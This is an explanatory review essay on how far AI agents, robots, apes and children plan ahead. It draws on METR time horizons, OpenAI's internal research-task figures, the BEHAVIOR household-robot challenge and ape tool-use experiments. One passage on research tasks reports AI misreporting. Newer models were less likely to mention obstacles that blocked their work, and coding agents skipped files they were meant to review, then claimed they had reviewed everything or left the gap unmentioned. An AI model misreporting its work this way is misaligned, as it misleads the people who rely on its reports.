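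P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its older set was running out of difficult ones. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours with that set was unreliable.

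The trend is more certain than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by no more than 10%. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

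METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of one person's continuous work that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an agent works alone for that long. The horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead the agent planned. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems, so even a person who spent 27 hours on it couldn't have planned all the steps in advance.

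In a task that METR counts as long, later work depends on what the agent has already tried, so the agent needs to keep track of its progress and respond to failures, even if it never plans more than an hour ahead. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

Models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and METR staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

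### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Real work is usually messier than a test with an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks that the company's own staff hand to them. The main figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
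| Would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not all come from better agents. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. In October, doubling the length of the task reduced the success rate by 11 percentage points, from 46% to 35%, while the two kinds of work in the table differ by 54 points. If each hour carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length would have reduced the success rate to about 21%.

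Fitting METR's curve to just the two October figures gives a rough estimate of the 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. It estimates that METR's tests would give comparable models horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's.

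The gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures is real, but it doesn't show that METR's chart is wrong, because the two measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite way to succeed, whereas a researcher's request may leave out something important or turn out to be impossible. OpenAI's figures also exclude any task in which a person stepped in, even with a single short reply. METR's horizon is therefore more useful for judging what an agent can do with a well-defined problem, while OpenAI's figures better indicate how often it can work without help in a research lab.

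An agent that gets stuck can still be useful if it reports the problem. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests its newest models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. On a long task, failing to report a problem can do more harm than the problem itself, because whoever does the next step will assume the last one worked.

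### Running a business and finishing a game

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep going while conditions change. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens.

According to Wang and colleagues, every model in the original study had runs that broke down. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others got stuck in loops. The breakdowns didn't coincide with when the space for the history filled up, so running out of space did not appear to be the cause.

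Backlund and Petersson also had one person play for five hours, and that person turned the starting $500 into about $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs but finished its worst run with $476. This comparison relies on one person and a model released in 2024, so it is poor evidence about whether a person or an AI system would do better today. It does show how an average can hide a bad run. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that long runs tend to end either well or in disaster, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

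Long video games raise similar problems. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a game that takes most people a few dozen hours. The first run took about 813 hours and the second, with an improved harness, about 406. The model spent much of that time thinking, so the hours don't show how many extra moves it made. A more telling problem was that false beliefs about the game got into the model's goals and summaries. The model could then spend a very long time pursuing something impossible, because each new decision started from the same false record.

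### Dividing the work among agents

One way to manage a long plan is to split it among several agents, so that each has less to remember. In Magentic-One, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues studied, a coordinating agent divides the task among agents that browse the web, read files, write code or run commands. Similar teams of agents have found new results in mathematics.

But dividing a plan among agents can make it fail in new ways. Two agents may change the same file, or each may assume that the other is responsible for a step. In ten of the 95 failed runs, the error occurred at the start, in how the agents passed on the goal or divided the work.

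A single coordinator is also a weak point. In experiments that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers corrupted messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, because the correct information could reach an agent by another route. Teams with a chain of command, or with agents working one after another, completed about 3%. Some failures had little to do with planning. In 26 of 58 failed Magentic-One runs, a content filter shut down the coordinator, and the harness then gave a final answer that none of the agents had produced.

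People still set the direction in many of these arrangements. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, five times a day to work on eight software projects. The agents sort through bug reports, fix failing builds and add features that Holloran requested the night before. Holloran then reviews their changes and decides which to accept.

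The projects have run this way for five months, but the agents don't need a five-month plan. Each session can start from the current code and the list of open requests, which together serve as the system's memory. Holloran chooses which features to build and judges whether the result is good enough. This is only one developer's account, and a company with more agents might delegate more of those choices.

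### How far ahead people plan

Some human plans last for years. The European Space Agency launched its Rosetta probe in March 2004 to reach a comet in August 2014. On the way, the probe had to fly past Earth three times and Mars once, using their gravity to change its course. Each flyby was a subgoal, and missing one could have ruined the mission. The agency had already replanned the mission before launch, after a rocket failure in 2002 caused a delay that put its original target comet out of reach.

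Rosetta's planners had computers and written procedures, and new staff could take over when others left. No single person kept the whole plan in their head. It would be unfair to compare their plan with what a language model can do without notes, or to compare a team of agents with one person.

Individuals also make plans that last for years, though usually with few details. A teenager who wants to become a surgeon may choose science subjects more than a decade before operating on anyone, knowing that medical school comes before surgical training but not what will happen in any particular week. Working out the details later keeps the plan manageable, and agents that fill in their next steps as they go do something similar. However, the teenager chose the goal and must keep caring about it for years while wanting other things too. Apes have saved tools overnight, a much shorter time, and the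 agents in these tests mostly worked toward goals that someone else had given them.

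## Plans carried out in the physical world

The agents in the previous section worked mostly on computers, where the same command normally has the same effect. A robot, however, can send its hand the same command twice and pick up a cup only once. In a leading contest for household robots in simulated homes, the system that placed second in 2026 completed 41% of its attempts after training on 200 human demonstrations of each task. Mistakes in handling objects seem to cause the largest share of failures. But robots also often fail to carry out one step in a way that makes the next possible, which is at least partly a failure of planning.

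### What a body adds

A chess player can see the whole board, and a piece stays where the player puts it. An ape or a robot sees only part of a room and has to remember the rest. Its arm can move in endless slightly different ways, so it has no list of legal moves to search. Objects slip and roll, so the planner can't assume that it has reached the state it predicted. Some mistakes, such as smashing a glass, can't be undone.

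A physical task also takes a huge number of small movements. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest that uses a simulated robot. People steering the robot took just under six minutes per task on average, or about 10,500 commands at 30 a second. Each command has 23 numbers for the robot's base, torso, arms and grippers. No planner could search through sequences like that, so a robot needs a plan with far fewer, larger steps and some way to turn each step into movement.

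The world also keeps changing while the planner thinks. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, treat planning as a cost in time. If planning takes α units of time per step, making and carrying out a plan of k steps takes

T = αk + k

With α at 0.5, a ten-step plan takes 15 units of time, so an agent that could reach the same place in 12 moves without planning would get there sooner. On small navigation and movement tasks, Labiosa and Hanna's agent learned when it could simply react and when it needed to plan. It reached its goals sooner than agents that always planned or always reacted.

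### What it takes to crack a nut

Written out for a planning program, cracking a nut takes three actions: put the nut on the anvil, pick up the hammer, and strike. Any current language model could put these in order. *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* points out that a chimpanzee must also produce two spatial relations in sequence, first between nut and anvil and then between hammer and nut. At Bossou both tools are loose stones. The hammers weigh 0.7 kg on average and the anvils 2.1 kg, according to *The fourth dimension of tool use*. Each action depends on details that the three-step plan leaves out:

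| Action | What to perceive | What to predict | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the nut on the anvil | Where the stone is flat and level | Whether the nut will stay there | Move the nut or turn the stone if the nut rolls |
| Pick up the hammer | The stone's weight and flat side | Whether it can break the shell | Change the grip or choose another stone |
| Strike | Where the nut and the other hand are | How hard a blow will open the shell without crushing the kernel | Hit harder or softer, or put the nut back |

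Choosing the hammer can also require some foresight. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, chimpanzees prefer heavier hammers when the anvil is close and lighter ones when they have to carry them further. Musgrave and colleagues note that the chimpanzees do this even when they can't see the anvil.

Nut cracking is easy only for a chimpanzee that has learned it. Young chimpanzees at Bossou first crack nuts between the ages of three and a half and six, and some never learn. A fair comparison would therefore allow a robot to practice too.

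### Animal tests for AI systems

Animal-AI is a simulated arena where AI systems face versions of the tests that psychologists give to animals. The player controls a ball that can move and turn but sees only what is in front of it. The player scores by touching green and yellow balls and has to avoid red ones. In 2019, more than 60 AI systems entered a competition with 900 tasks, three versions of each of 300 tests. The systems' developers knew which objects might appear but hadn't seen the tasks.

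In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues gave 40 of these tasks to 52 children aged six to ten and compared the children with 30 of the competing agents. The table shows how the two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, ranked among the children. An agent at the 90th percentile would have done better than about 90% of the children.

| Type of task | ironbar's percentile | Trrrrr's percentile |
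|---|---|---|
| Reach food in an open space | 97 | 46 |
| Choose the better reward | 38 | 72 |
| Get around walls, ramps and tunnels | 12 | 4 |
| Avoid dangerous areas | 79 | 75 |
| Work out where a reward must be | 33 | 48 |
| Do earlier tasks in unfamiliar colours | 1 | 18 |
| Do earlier tasks while the lights go out at times | 62 | 74 |
| Keep track of objects that move out of sight | 25 | 0 |
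| Compare quantities | 11 | 11 |
| Use objects to get a reward | 32 | 21 |

On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the 30 agents earned 34%, though the children had twice as long for each task. The agents struggled even to walk up to a reward when the walls and floor were an unfamiliar colour, which suggests they were following a habit rather than a plan. Both groups did poorly at using objects as tools. The controls may have caused some of the difficulty, since the children's results depended more clearly on video game experience than on age.

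The tasks in which the lights go out are meant to test whether a player can keep following a plan without seeing. But *The Animal-AI Environment* (2025) found that a hand-written agent following simple rules was competitive on them, so they may require little planning. The researchers also trained two standard learning agents on one version of every test. Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model, would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, just ahead of the hand-written agent in 27th. PPO, which has no world model, would have come 61st, one place behind an agent that moved at random. The world model seems to have helped, but neither agent came close to the children's results.

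Language models did badly too, at least in 2024. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models controlled the ball with short scripts, such as "turn 90 degrees, then go forward ten units". They managed some of the simplest tasks but were far behind the children. However, they received only one image after each script, so a model could turn past a reward without seeing it. They also often lined up with a reward but narrowly missed it.

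There don't seem to be any Animal-AI results for the leading models of 2026, and these older scores are weak evidence of how those models would do. Nobody seems to have given the tasks to chimpanzees either, although chimpanzees have learned to find hidden fruit in a different virtual world.

### How robots turn plans into movement

Many current robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in camera images, and usually an instruction, and outputs a short stretch of movement. The main model in He and colleagues' system produces about two seconds of movement at a time, so a separate network estimates how far the task has progressed. The robot then switches to a version of the model that specialises in, say, opening or placing things.

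Other systems use a language model as the planner. The model looks at the scene and chooses a subgoal, such as "pick up the cup". The controller tries to reach it, then the model looks at the result and chooses again. Subgoals carry the same risk here as in Sokoban. *MoMaStage* (2026) points out that a skill can succeed and still leave the robot in a state from which the next skill can't start. A robot that carries food to the fridge in both hands has no hand free to open the door.

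### Household tasks in 2026

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, with about 20 hours of human demonstrations for each. In the test, the robot had to work alone and finish within one and a half times the average human time. *Foresight* (2026) reports that on four of these tasks, the winning system from 2025 needed an average of 8,557 simulator steps for a successful run, and that setting mousetraps took about 13,700.

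The system built by He and colleagues came second in the 2026 contest, completing 41.2% of its attempts in the official private test. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, it scored 0.615 out of 1, compared with 0.260 for the 2025 winner. The contests differed, though, because half of the 2026 tasks were new and the time limits were shorter.

The demonstrations had already shown each robot what to do and in what order, so a high score is mostly evidence that a system can carry out a familiar plan in a new layout. A system can fail even at this when the layout changes in an unexpected way. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its new system scored zero at cooking bacon in all ten test kitchens, though the system's 2025 predecessor had scored 0.757. In seven of the kitchens, the bacon was on a lower fridge shelf than in any demonstration.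 The shelf can't have been the only problem, because the system also failed in the other three.

Larchenko and colleagues finished ninth, completing 27.3% of attempts. They let GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks that their learned controller did badly. Astra first practised each task in the simulator, where it could study human demonstrations, try the same part of a task repeatedly and check which conditions of the goal it had met. It wrote down what worked, and each test began from a frozen copy of its practice session. During the test, Astra looked at the camera images, measured distances and chose one target at a time, such as a position for the hand. Ordinary control software calculated the joint movements.

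On these tasks Astra scored 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned controller. The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose tasks on which the controller was weak. But Astra could also apply what it had learned to new layouts, where it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts in practice sessions.

A typical attempt by Astra cost tens of dollars and took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the events would have taken in reality. The simulation paused whenever Astra was thinking. In a real kitchen, a pan of bacon keeps heating while a robot plans, so these scores probably overstate how well the same system would do there.

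### Planning, sight or movement?

A low success rate doesn't show which part of a robot failed. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang who studied failures in teams of agents) is the clearest attempt to find out. Its robot, also simulated, used a language model to plan and a learned controller to move. The controller succeeded at single skills 80% of the time, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 attempts at tasks with 2 to 15 parts.

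Much of this drop could come from small errors adding up. If a robot has an 80% chance of completing each part, its chance of completing seven in a row is 0.8⁷, or 21%, even with a perfect plan. Wang and colleagues identified the first error in each of the 81 failures that the robot never recovered from. AI systems suggested labels for these errors, and people checked the labels.

| Main cause of failure | Share of failures | Typical example |
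|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | 21% | Going for the wrong object, or losing track of what is already done |
| Getting into position | 26% | Stopping near the right object, but where the arm can't use it |
| Handling objects | 53% | Missing a grasp or putting something down inaccurately |

By this count, planning causes the fewest failures. But choosing where to stand is partly planning, because the right place depends on what the arm has to do next. If bad positioning counts as a planning failure, planning accounts for 47% of failures and handling for 53%.

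Wang and colleagues then fixed one problem after another without changing the learned controller. Giving the planner a summary of a human demonstration and a searchable memory of what the robot had seen raised success from 19% to 29%. Helping the robot choose a better position raised it to 40%, and correcting the position of its hand raised it to 47%. On a real robot, all the changes together raised success on two tasks from 5 of 20 attempts to 13 of 20. Help with planning accounted for 10 of the 28 points gained, so planning matters more than one would expect from its 21% share. Part of this help was showing the planner the order in which a person had done the task.

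Larchenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten tasks that their systems attempted in both years. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 to about 7, while failures of dexterity stayed at around 30. They traced many of the earlier ordering errors to training data in which operators had kept moving after finishing the task. In one task that still went wrong, the system correctly identified the stage it was at, but sometimes reached for the books before putting the storage box in place. It didn't act on information it had, much like the chess network that found a sacrifice and then played a safer move.

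Visual errors clearly matter, but they are harder to count because Wang and colleagues count errors in locating an object as handling errors. Astra missed objects by centimetres when it estimated their positions from camera images, and Larchenko and colleagues solved this by giving it exact distances from a depth sensor. They found that improving Astra's tools helped more than changing its instructions. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that most of the leading models tested scored below the average three-year-old on a separate test of skills such as following a line through a maze. Newer models may do better.

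The evidence suggests that on tasks robots have been shown how to do, errors in sight and movement together cause more failures than choosing the wrong next step. There is much less evidence about tasks they haven't been shown, where working out the order of steps should be harder.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems trained mainly on text will never plan as animals do. He proposed an alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

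Part of the argument is that text leaves out much of what animals learn about the physical world by watching and moving. People rarely write down how a nut rolls or how a full cup feels, since everyone already knows. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text.

LeCun thinks a planner needs a world model to compare the results of possible actions before choosing one. A language model's basic design does not require it to make this comparison.

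LeCun also argues that long plans need several layers. To get from New York to Paris, a traveller first plans to reach the airport, then to find a taxi there, and only then to stand up and walk to the door, rather than planning the whole trip as muscle movements. Each layer needs its own predictions, and the higher ones have to ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the colour of the taxi. LeCun therefore proposes training world models on video to predict an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel.

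### Replies from language models and video models

Some recent evidence supports LeCun. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes language models' systematic errors about the physical world to a lack of physical grounding. *ENACT* (2025) used household scenes to test models that can process images, without asking them to move anything. The models were better at inferring the actions that had led to a series of views than at predicting the views that a series of actions would produce, and planning depends on such predictions.

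But models trained largely on text have learned more about the physical world than LeCun's argument suggests. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli (2026) let GPT-5.1 steer a real wheeled robot. The model kept track of where objects were after they left the camera's view and predicted some effects of its own movements. In one case it bumped into an object and then reversed to see what had happened. The study was exploratory, and the BEHAVIOR results are stronger evidence. He and colleagues report that another team's system, controlled by GPT-6 Astra, completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. That is close to their own 41%, though the 37% comes from the other team's own evaluation. Each task took an average of more than 70 million tokens and over 400 minutes, including preparation.

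These results are evidence against the claim that such a model can't plan in the physical world at all. They don't show that text alone is enough, because Astra also works with images, had demonstrations to learn from, and was trained on data that outsiders don't fully know. It also relied on separate software for the fast, continuous part of the task, which an animal handles by itself.

Video-trained world models are closer to what LeCun proposes. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm controlled by the model could pick up and move objects in laboratories where it had not been trained. The model predicted the results of many possible movements and chose those that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. This is planning in the full sense, but only a short way ahead. To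 move an object from one place to another, the model also needed pictures of the stages in between, which people supplied as subgoals.

He and colleagues built their system on Cosmos 3, a model that can generate both video and robot movements. They present its second place as evidence that such models can handle long household tasks, but they didn't test how much each part of the system contributed. Predicting a video of one movement is also different from comparing the results of several. They cite experiments with a related system, Fast-WAM, which performed much worse without video in its training but declined less when it stopped generating future video as it acted. A robot may therefore learn from video how objects behave without looking ahead when it acts. The layers also remain mostly separate, since He and colleagues' system relies on another network to track its progress through the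 task.

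## Finding a new use for an object

The household robots learned their tasks from human demonstrations. Without a demonstration, a planner may have to invent a new use for an object. Chimpanzees can do this, though not reliably, and young children are surprisingly bad at it. In the largest written test of this ability, AI models chose the intended object about half the time, but the intended part of it only about a fifth of the time. People who tried a sample of the same tasks did slightly worse, so the low scores are poor evidence that the models are less inventive than people.

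### Köhler's boxes and canes

During the First World War, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler set problems for a group of chimpanzees on Tenerife. When he hung fruit out of reach, some dragged a box underneath and climbed onto it, and some later stacked several boxes. A chimpanzee called Sultan had two hollow canes, each too short to reach a banana outside the bars. He failed for more than an hour, even after Köhler put a finger into the end of one cane as a hint. Later, while playing with the canes, he happened to hold them in a straight line. He pushed the thinner one into the thicker one, ran to the bars and pulled in the banana.

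Köhler called solutions like this *insight*, meaning that the animal had grasped how the parts of the problem fitted together. Sultan probably joined the canes partly by luck, but he then ran straight to the bars, so he seems to have seen at once that he could reach farther with a longer cane.

Köhler's chimpanzees came from the wild, so nobody knew what they had already done with sticks and boxes. In 1945 Herbert Birch tested six young chimpanzees with little experience of sticks. Only two used a stick to rake in food, and one of those two had used sticks before. After three days of playing with sticks, all six solved the problem quickly. Paul Schiller later found that most chimpanzees would fit two sticks together in play, even when there was no food to reach.

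Even pigeons can show what looks like insight. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box toward a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck a picture of a banana. They then hung the picture out of reach and placed the box some distance away. The pigeons looked back and forth, pushed the box under the picture, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that hadn't learned to push a box toward a target failed.

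A sudden solution therefore isn't proof of insight. But earlier play doesn't rule out planning either, since people also invent things by combining familiar actions. Play may teach a chimpanzee that sticks fit together, but the chimpanzee still has to connect that with getting the banana. Researchers still disagree about whether it predicts the result or responds to each new situation, and nobody can settle that by watching a single success.

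### Raising a peanut and bending a hook

In a more recent test, a peanut floats in a little water at the bottom of a tall, transparent tube. The tube is too narrow for an ape's hand, so the ape has to add water until the peanut rises within reach. In 2007 Natacha Mendes, Daniel Hanus and Josep Call tested five orangutans. All five fetched water in their mouths and spat it into the tube on their first trial, using three mouthfuls on average. In 2011 Hanus and colleagues reported results from more apes and from children, who could pour water from a jug.

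| Group | Share that got the peanut |
|---|---|
| Orangutans, 2007 | 100% |
| Orangutans, 2011 | 0% |
| Chimpanzees and gorillas, first 2011 experiment | 0% |
| Chimpanzees, second 2011 experiment | 20% |
| 4-year-olds | 8% |
| 8-year-olds | 58% |

All five orangutans in the first group solved the task, but not all of those in a second group did, so five animals were too few to show what orangutans can usually do. The successful chimpanzees added water only when they needed it to reach the nut, which suggests that they weren't just spitting at the tube. The comparison with children is rough, because the children had a jug of water nearby, which is itself a hint.

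Hanus and colleagues suspected that the first group of chimpanzees had struggled because of *functional fixedness*, in which knowing an object's usual purpose makes it harder to think of another. The chimpanzees were used to drinking from their water dispenser, so they may not have thought of the water as a tool. The evidence for this was only suggestive, but people have the same trouble. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, they are less likely to think of using a box as a shelf if it is full of tacks.

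Children also struggle to make a simple hook. In 2002 a New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a similar problem in 2011, using a pipe cleaner. Four- to seven-year-olds chose a ready-made hook as the right tool, but three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make one. Only the eight-year-olds did as well as adults. Handling the materials first didn't help, but even the youngest children could easily make a hook after watching someone do it. The children could recognise a hook and bend one, so they failed because they didn't think of bending the pipe cleaner.

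Orangutans aren't known to make hooks in the wild, but in a 2018 study, two of five captive orangutans made one in their first trial. That is impressive compared with the children's results, though five animals is again a very small sample.

### Sticking to a method that works

Once a chimpanzee has a successful method, it may not look for a better one. *Hardly habitual* (Jacobson and Hopper, 2019) describes several cases. In one, researchers stopped chimpanzees from shaking food out of a maze, and some never took up another method, even though they could watch others using one. In another, researchers changed a puzzle so that the old solution no longer worked, but more than a quarter of the chimpanzees' responses were still attempts to use it.

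Jacobson and Hopper thought that apes might stick to a method when they can't see why it works. They threaded five paper straws through a clear upright tube, four below a grape or peanut and one above it. The ape had to pull out the lower four to get the food. All six chimpanzees and all seven gorillas succeeded in their first trial, and 11 of the 13 did so without touching the useless top straw. Only a fifth of the possible orders for pulling out the straws avoid it, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

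The researchers then put only two straws below the food. Every ape switched to a shorter sequence, though the old one would still have worked. This is good evidence that chimpanzees don't always stick with a familiar method, but the switch was easy. An ape that had always started with the lowest straw would now get the food after two pulls without changing anything. Pulling fewer straws is also a much smaller change than finding a different kind of solution, as Jacobson and Hopper acknowledge.

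### Can apes go beyond what one ape could invent?

In 2009 Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed that apes have a *zone of latent solutions*, a set of techniques that any ape of the species could reinvent alone under the right conditions. Apes may pick up a technique sooner by watching others, but on this view they can't learn one outside the zone. People can, so each generation can build on inventions that nobody could have made from scratch.

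Vale, McGuigan and colleagues, in *Why do chimpanzees have diverse behavioral repertoires yet lack more complex cultures?*, tested this with 53 chimpanzees and a large puzzle box. The box had four levels, each with a better food than the last. A chimpanzee could reach the carrot on the first level by hand and the orange on the second with a short stick. For the apple, it had to lengthen a tool, either by fitting two pieces together or by removing a cuff from a folded tool and unfolding it. The strawberry required a long tool with a hook at the end. The useful tools were mixed with others that were too thick, short or flimsy.

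Forty-five of the chimpanzees worked in eight groups for eight hours per group, and eight worked alone for an hour each. Complex inventions were rare and depended on what the animals had done in earlier studies. The groups found more kinds of solution and got more food, but their solutions were no more complex than those of individuals. This fits the proposal by Tennie and colleagues. However, four of the eight lone chimpanzees had joined two objects together in earlier studies, compared with five of the 45 in groups. If experience matters as much as Vale and colleagues found, this difference would have made it harder for the groups to invent more complex solutions than the individuals did.

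Nut-cracking provides evidence against the proposal. In a study published in 2022, Kathelijne Koops and colleagues left nuts and stones for wild chimpanzees in Guinea that don't crack nuts. Groups of chimpanzees visited 35 times and explored the materials 11 times, but none cracked a nut. However, captive orangutans with no experience of nut-cracking have worked out how to do it, so the technique may be one that apes can discover but rarely do.

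The evidence from a 2024 experiment by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, a puzzle box and everything needed to open it, but none succeeded in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the method. Chimpanzees can evidently learn a skill from others that they had failed to invent. However, three months of failure doesn't prove that no chimpanzee could invent the method, and in this case people invented it.

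Human inventors therefore start with a big advantage, because they inherit so many techniques. A language model inherits many of them too, through text.

### Getting the right option to come to mind

The children who couldn't make a hook would probably have agreed that bending the pipe cleaner was a good idea if someone had suggested it. In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) call this a *failure of consideration*, meaning that the planner would recognise the right option as good but never thinks of it.

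Zhang and colleagues studied such failures with a simple game set in a train yard. The player has five moves to push cargo onto targets while a train crosses the grid. The train stops if it hits something. The player loses two points if the train hits valuable cargo and one if it hits cheap cargo. The player can also flip a switch to turn the train.

In practice rounds, flipping the switch often saved cargo without losing any points, and pushing cargo in front of the train was always a mistake. The test then added two kinds of problem in which the best move loses one point to save two. A "switch sacrifice" turns the train away from valuable cargo and into less valuable cargo. A "push sacrifice" shoves less valuable cargo in front of the train to stop it before it reaches valuable cargo.

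People solved 94.5% of the switch sacrifices but only 62.5% of the push sacrifices. After their first success with a push sacrifice, they became about 13 percentage points more likely to solve later ones, as one would expect if the idea had just occurred to them. They solved 36.9% of the push sacrifices when they had only seven seconds, and 59.7% when they had to wait seven seconds before moving.

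The researchers gave the same problems to a planning program that works roughly as AlphaZero does. A neural network learns from 200,000 practice grids to estimate the value of each move. The program then tries out whole sequences in simulation, usually following the move that looks best so far, and records the average result:

Q(s, a) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_n) / n

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and each G is the score that followed when the program tried it. One time in five, it picks a move at random.

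If the network badly undervalues a good move, the program rarely tries it, so the low estimate is rarely corrected. There are five possible actions at each step, and the program picks any given one at random 4% of the time. A plan that begins with two moves the network rates poorly would therefore come up about once in 625 simulations. The network undervalued pushing cargo in front of the train and overvalued flipping the switch. With few simulations, the program failed mainly on push sacrifices, as people in a hurry did.

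This directly compares people and an AI system on the same task, and the similarity is striking. But the explanation fits the program better than it fits people. Without its trained network, the program had no special difficulty with push sacrifices. People who skipped the practice rounds still solved only 15.6% of them under time pressure, compared with 53.1% of the switch sacrifices, so the practice can't have caused that difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people bring a similar bias from everyday life, where it rarely makes sense to cause one collision to prevent another. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

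Alternatively, people may have thought of the push and rejected it, as Leela's network sometimes does with a sacrifice in chess. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because the benefit of the push is obvious once a player thinks of it.

A program could check every sequence in the train yard, because five choices at each of five steps give only 3,125. Nobody can list every possible use of every object in a kitchen, so an inventor depends much more on what comes to mind.

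### Objects, parts and uses

In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find unusual uses for household objects. They had GPT-5.2 build a database that divides each object into parts and lists each part's attributes, such as its material, stiffness and wetness. GPT-5.2 then used these attributes to derive each part's *affordances*, the uses that its shape or material makes possible. The database has 3,816 entries, many of them versions of the same object in different conditions, and about 157,000 affordances.

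Each affordance has the form

f = (a, C_u, C_e, C_r)

where a is the action, C_u is any preparation the part needs, C_e is what the surroundings must provide, and C_r is what must be true of the thing it acts on. A glass lens from a pair of spectacles, for example, can cut tape. Someone has to break the lens first, and the tape must be thin and softer than glass. Nothing special is needed from the surroundings. GPT-5.2 also rated how natural each unusual use was, and this one got two out of five.

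To make each task, the researchers started with an affordance (a way an object can be used) and had GPT-5.2 write a problem that this use would solve, without naming the object. They then added three to twelve other objects. The tested model received a description of every object and its parts, and had to choose one part of one object and explain how to use it. Ten people with a science or engineering background tried 100 of the 14,280 tasks.

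| Who took the test | Intended object | Intended object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the best of ten models | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| People (100 tasks) | 45.0% | 14.6% |

The models did far better than random guessing, which would find the object about one time in seven and the right part of it about one time in fifty. But their average score fell by 63% when they also had to name the part. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise which object might be useful without understanding what makes it work. In a sample of failures, the most common problem was choosing an object with the wrong shape, material or mechanics for the job.

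The human scores fell by 68%, which undermines this reading. Qian and colleagues explain that people had to work from dense written descriptions and couldn't see the objects. That probably accounts for much of the low human score, but it also means the test isn't a good measure of how inventive people are in a real kitchen.

A version in which models had to ask for each object's description gives better evidence that they can fail to consider the right object. On a sample of the tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3%. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had looked at the intended object only 8.3% of the time. It usually answered after looking at two or three objects. But its score was low even when it was given every description, so failing to look was only part of the problem.

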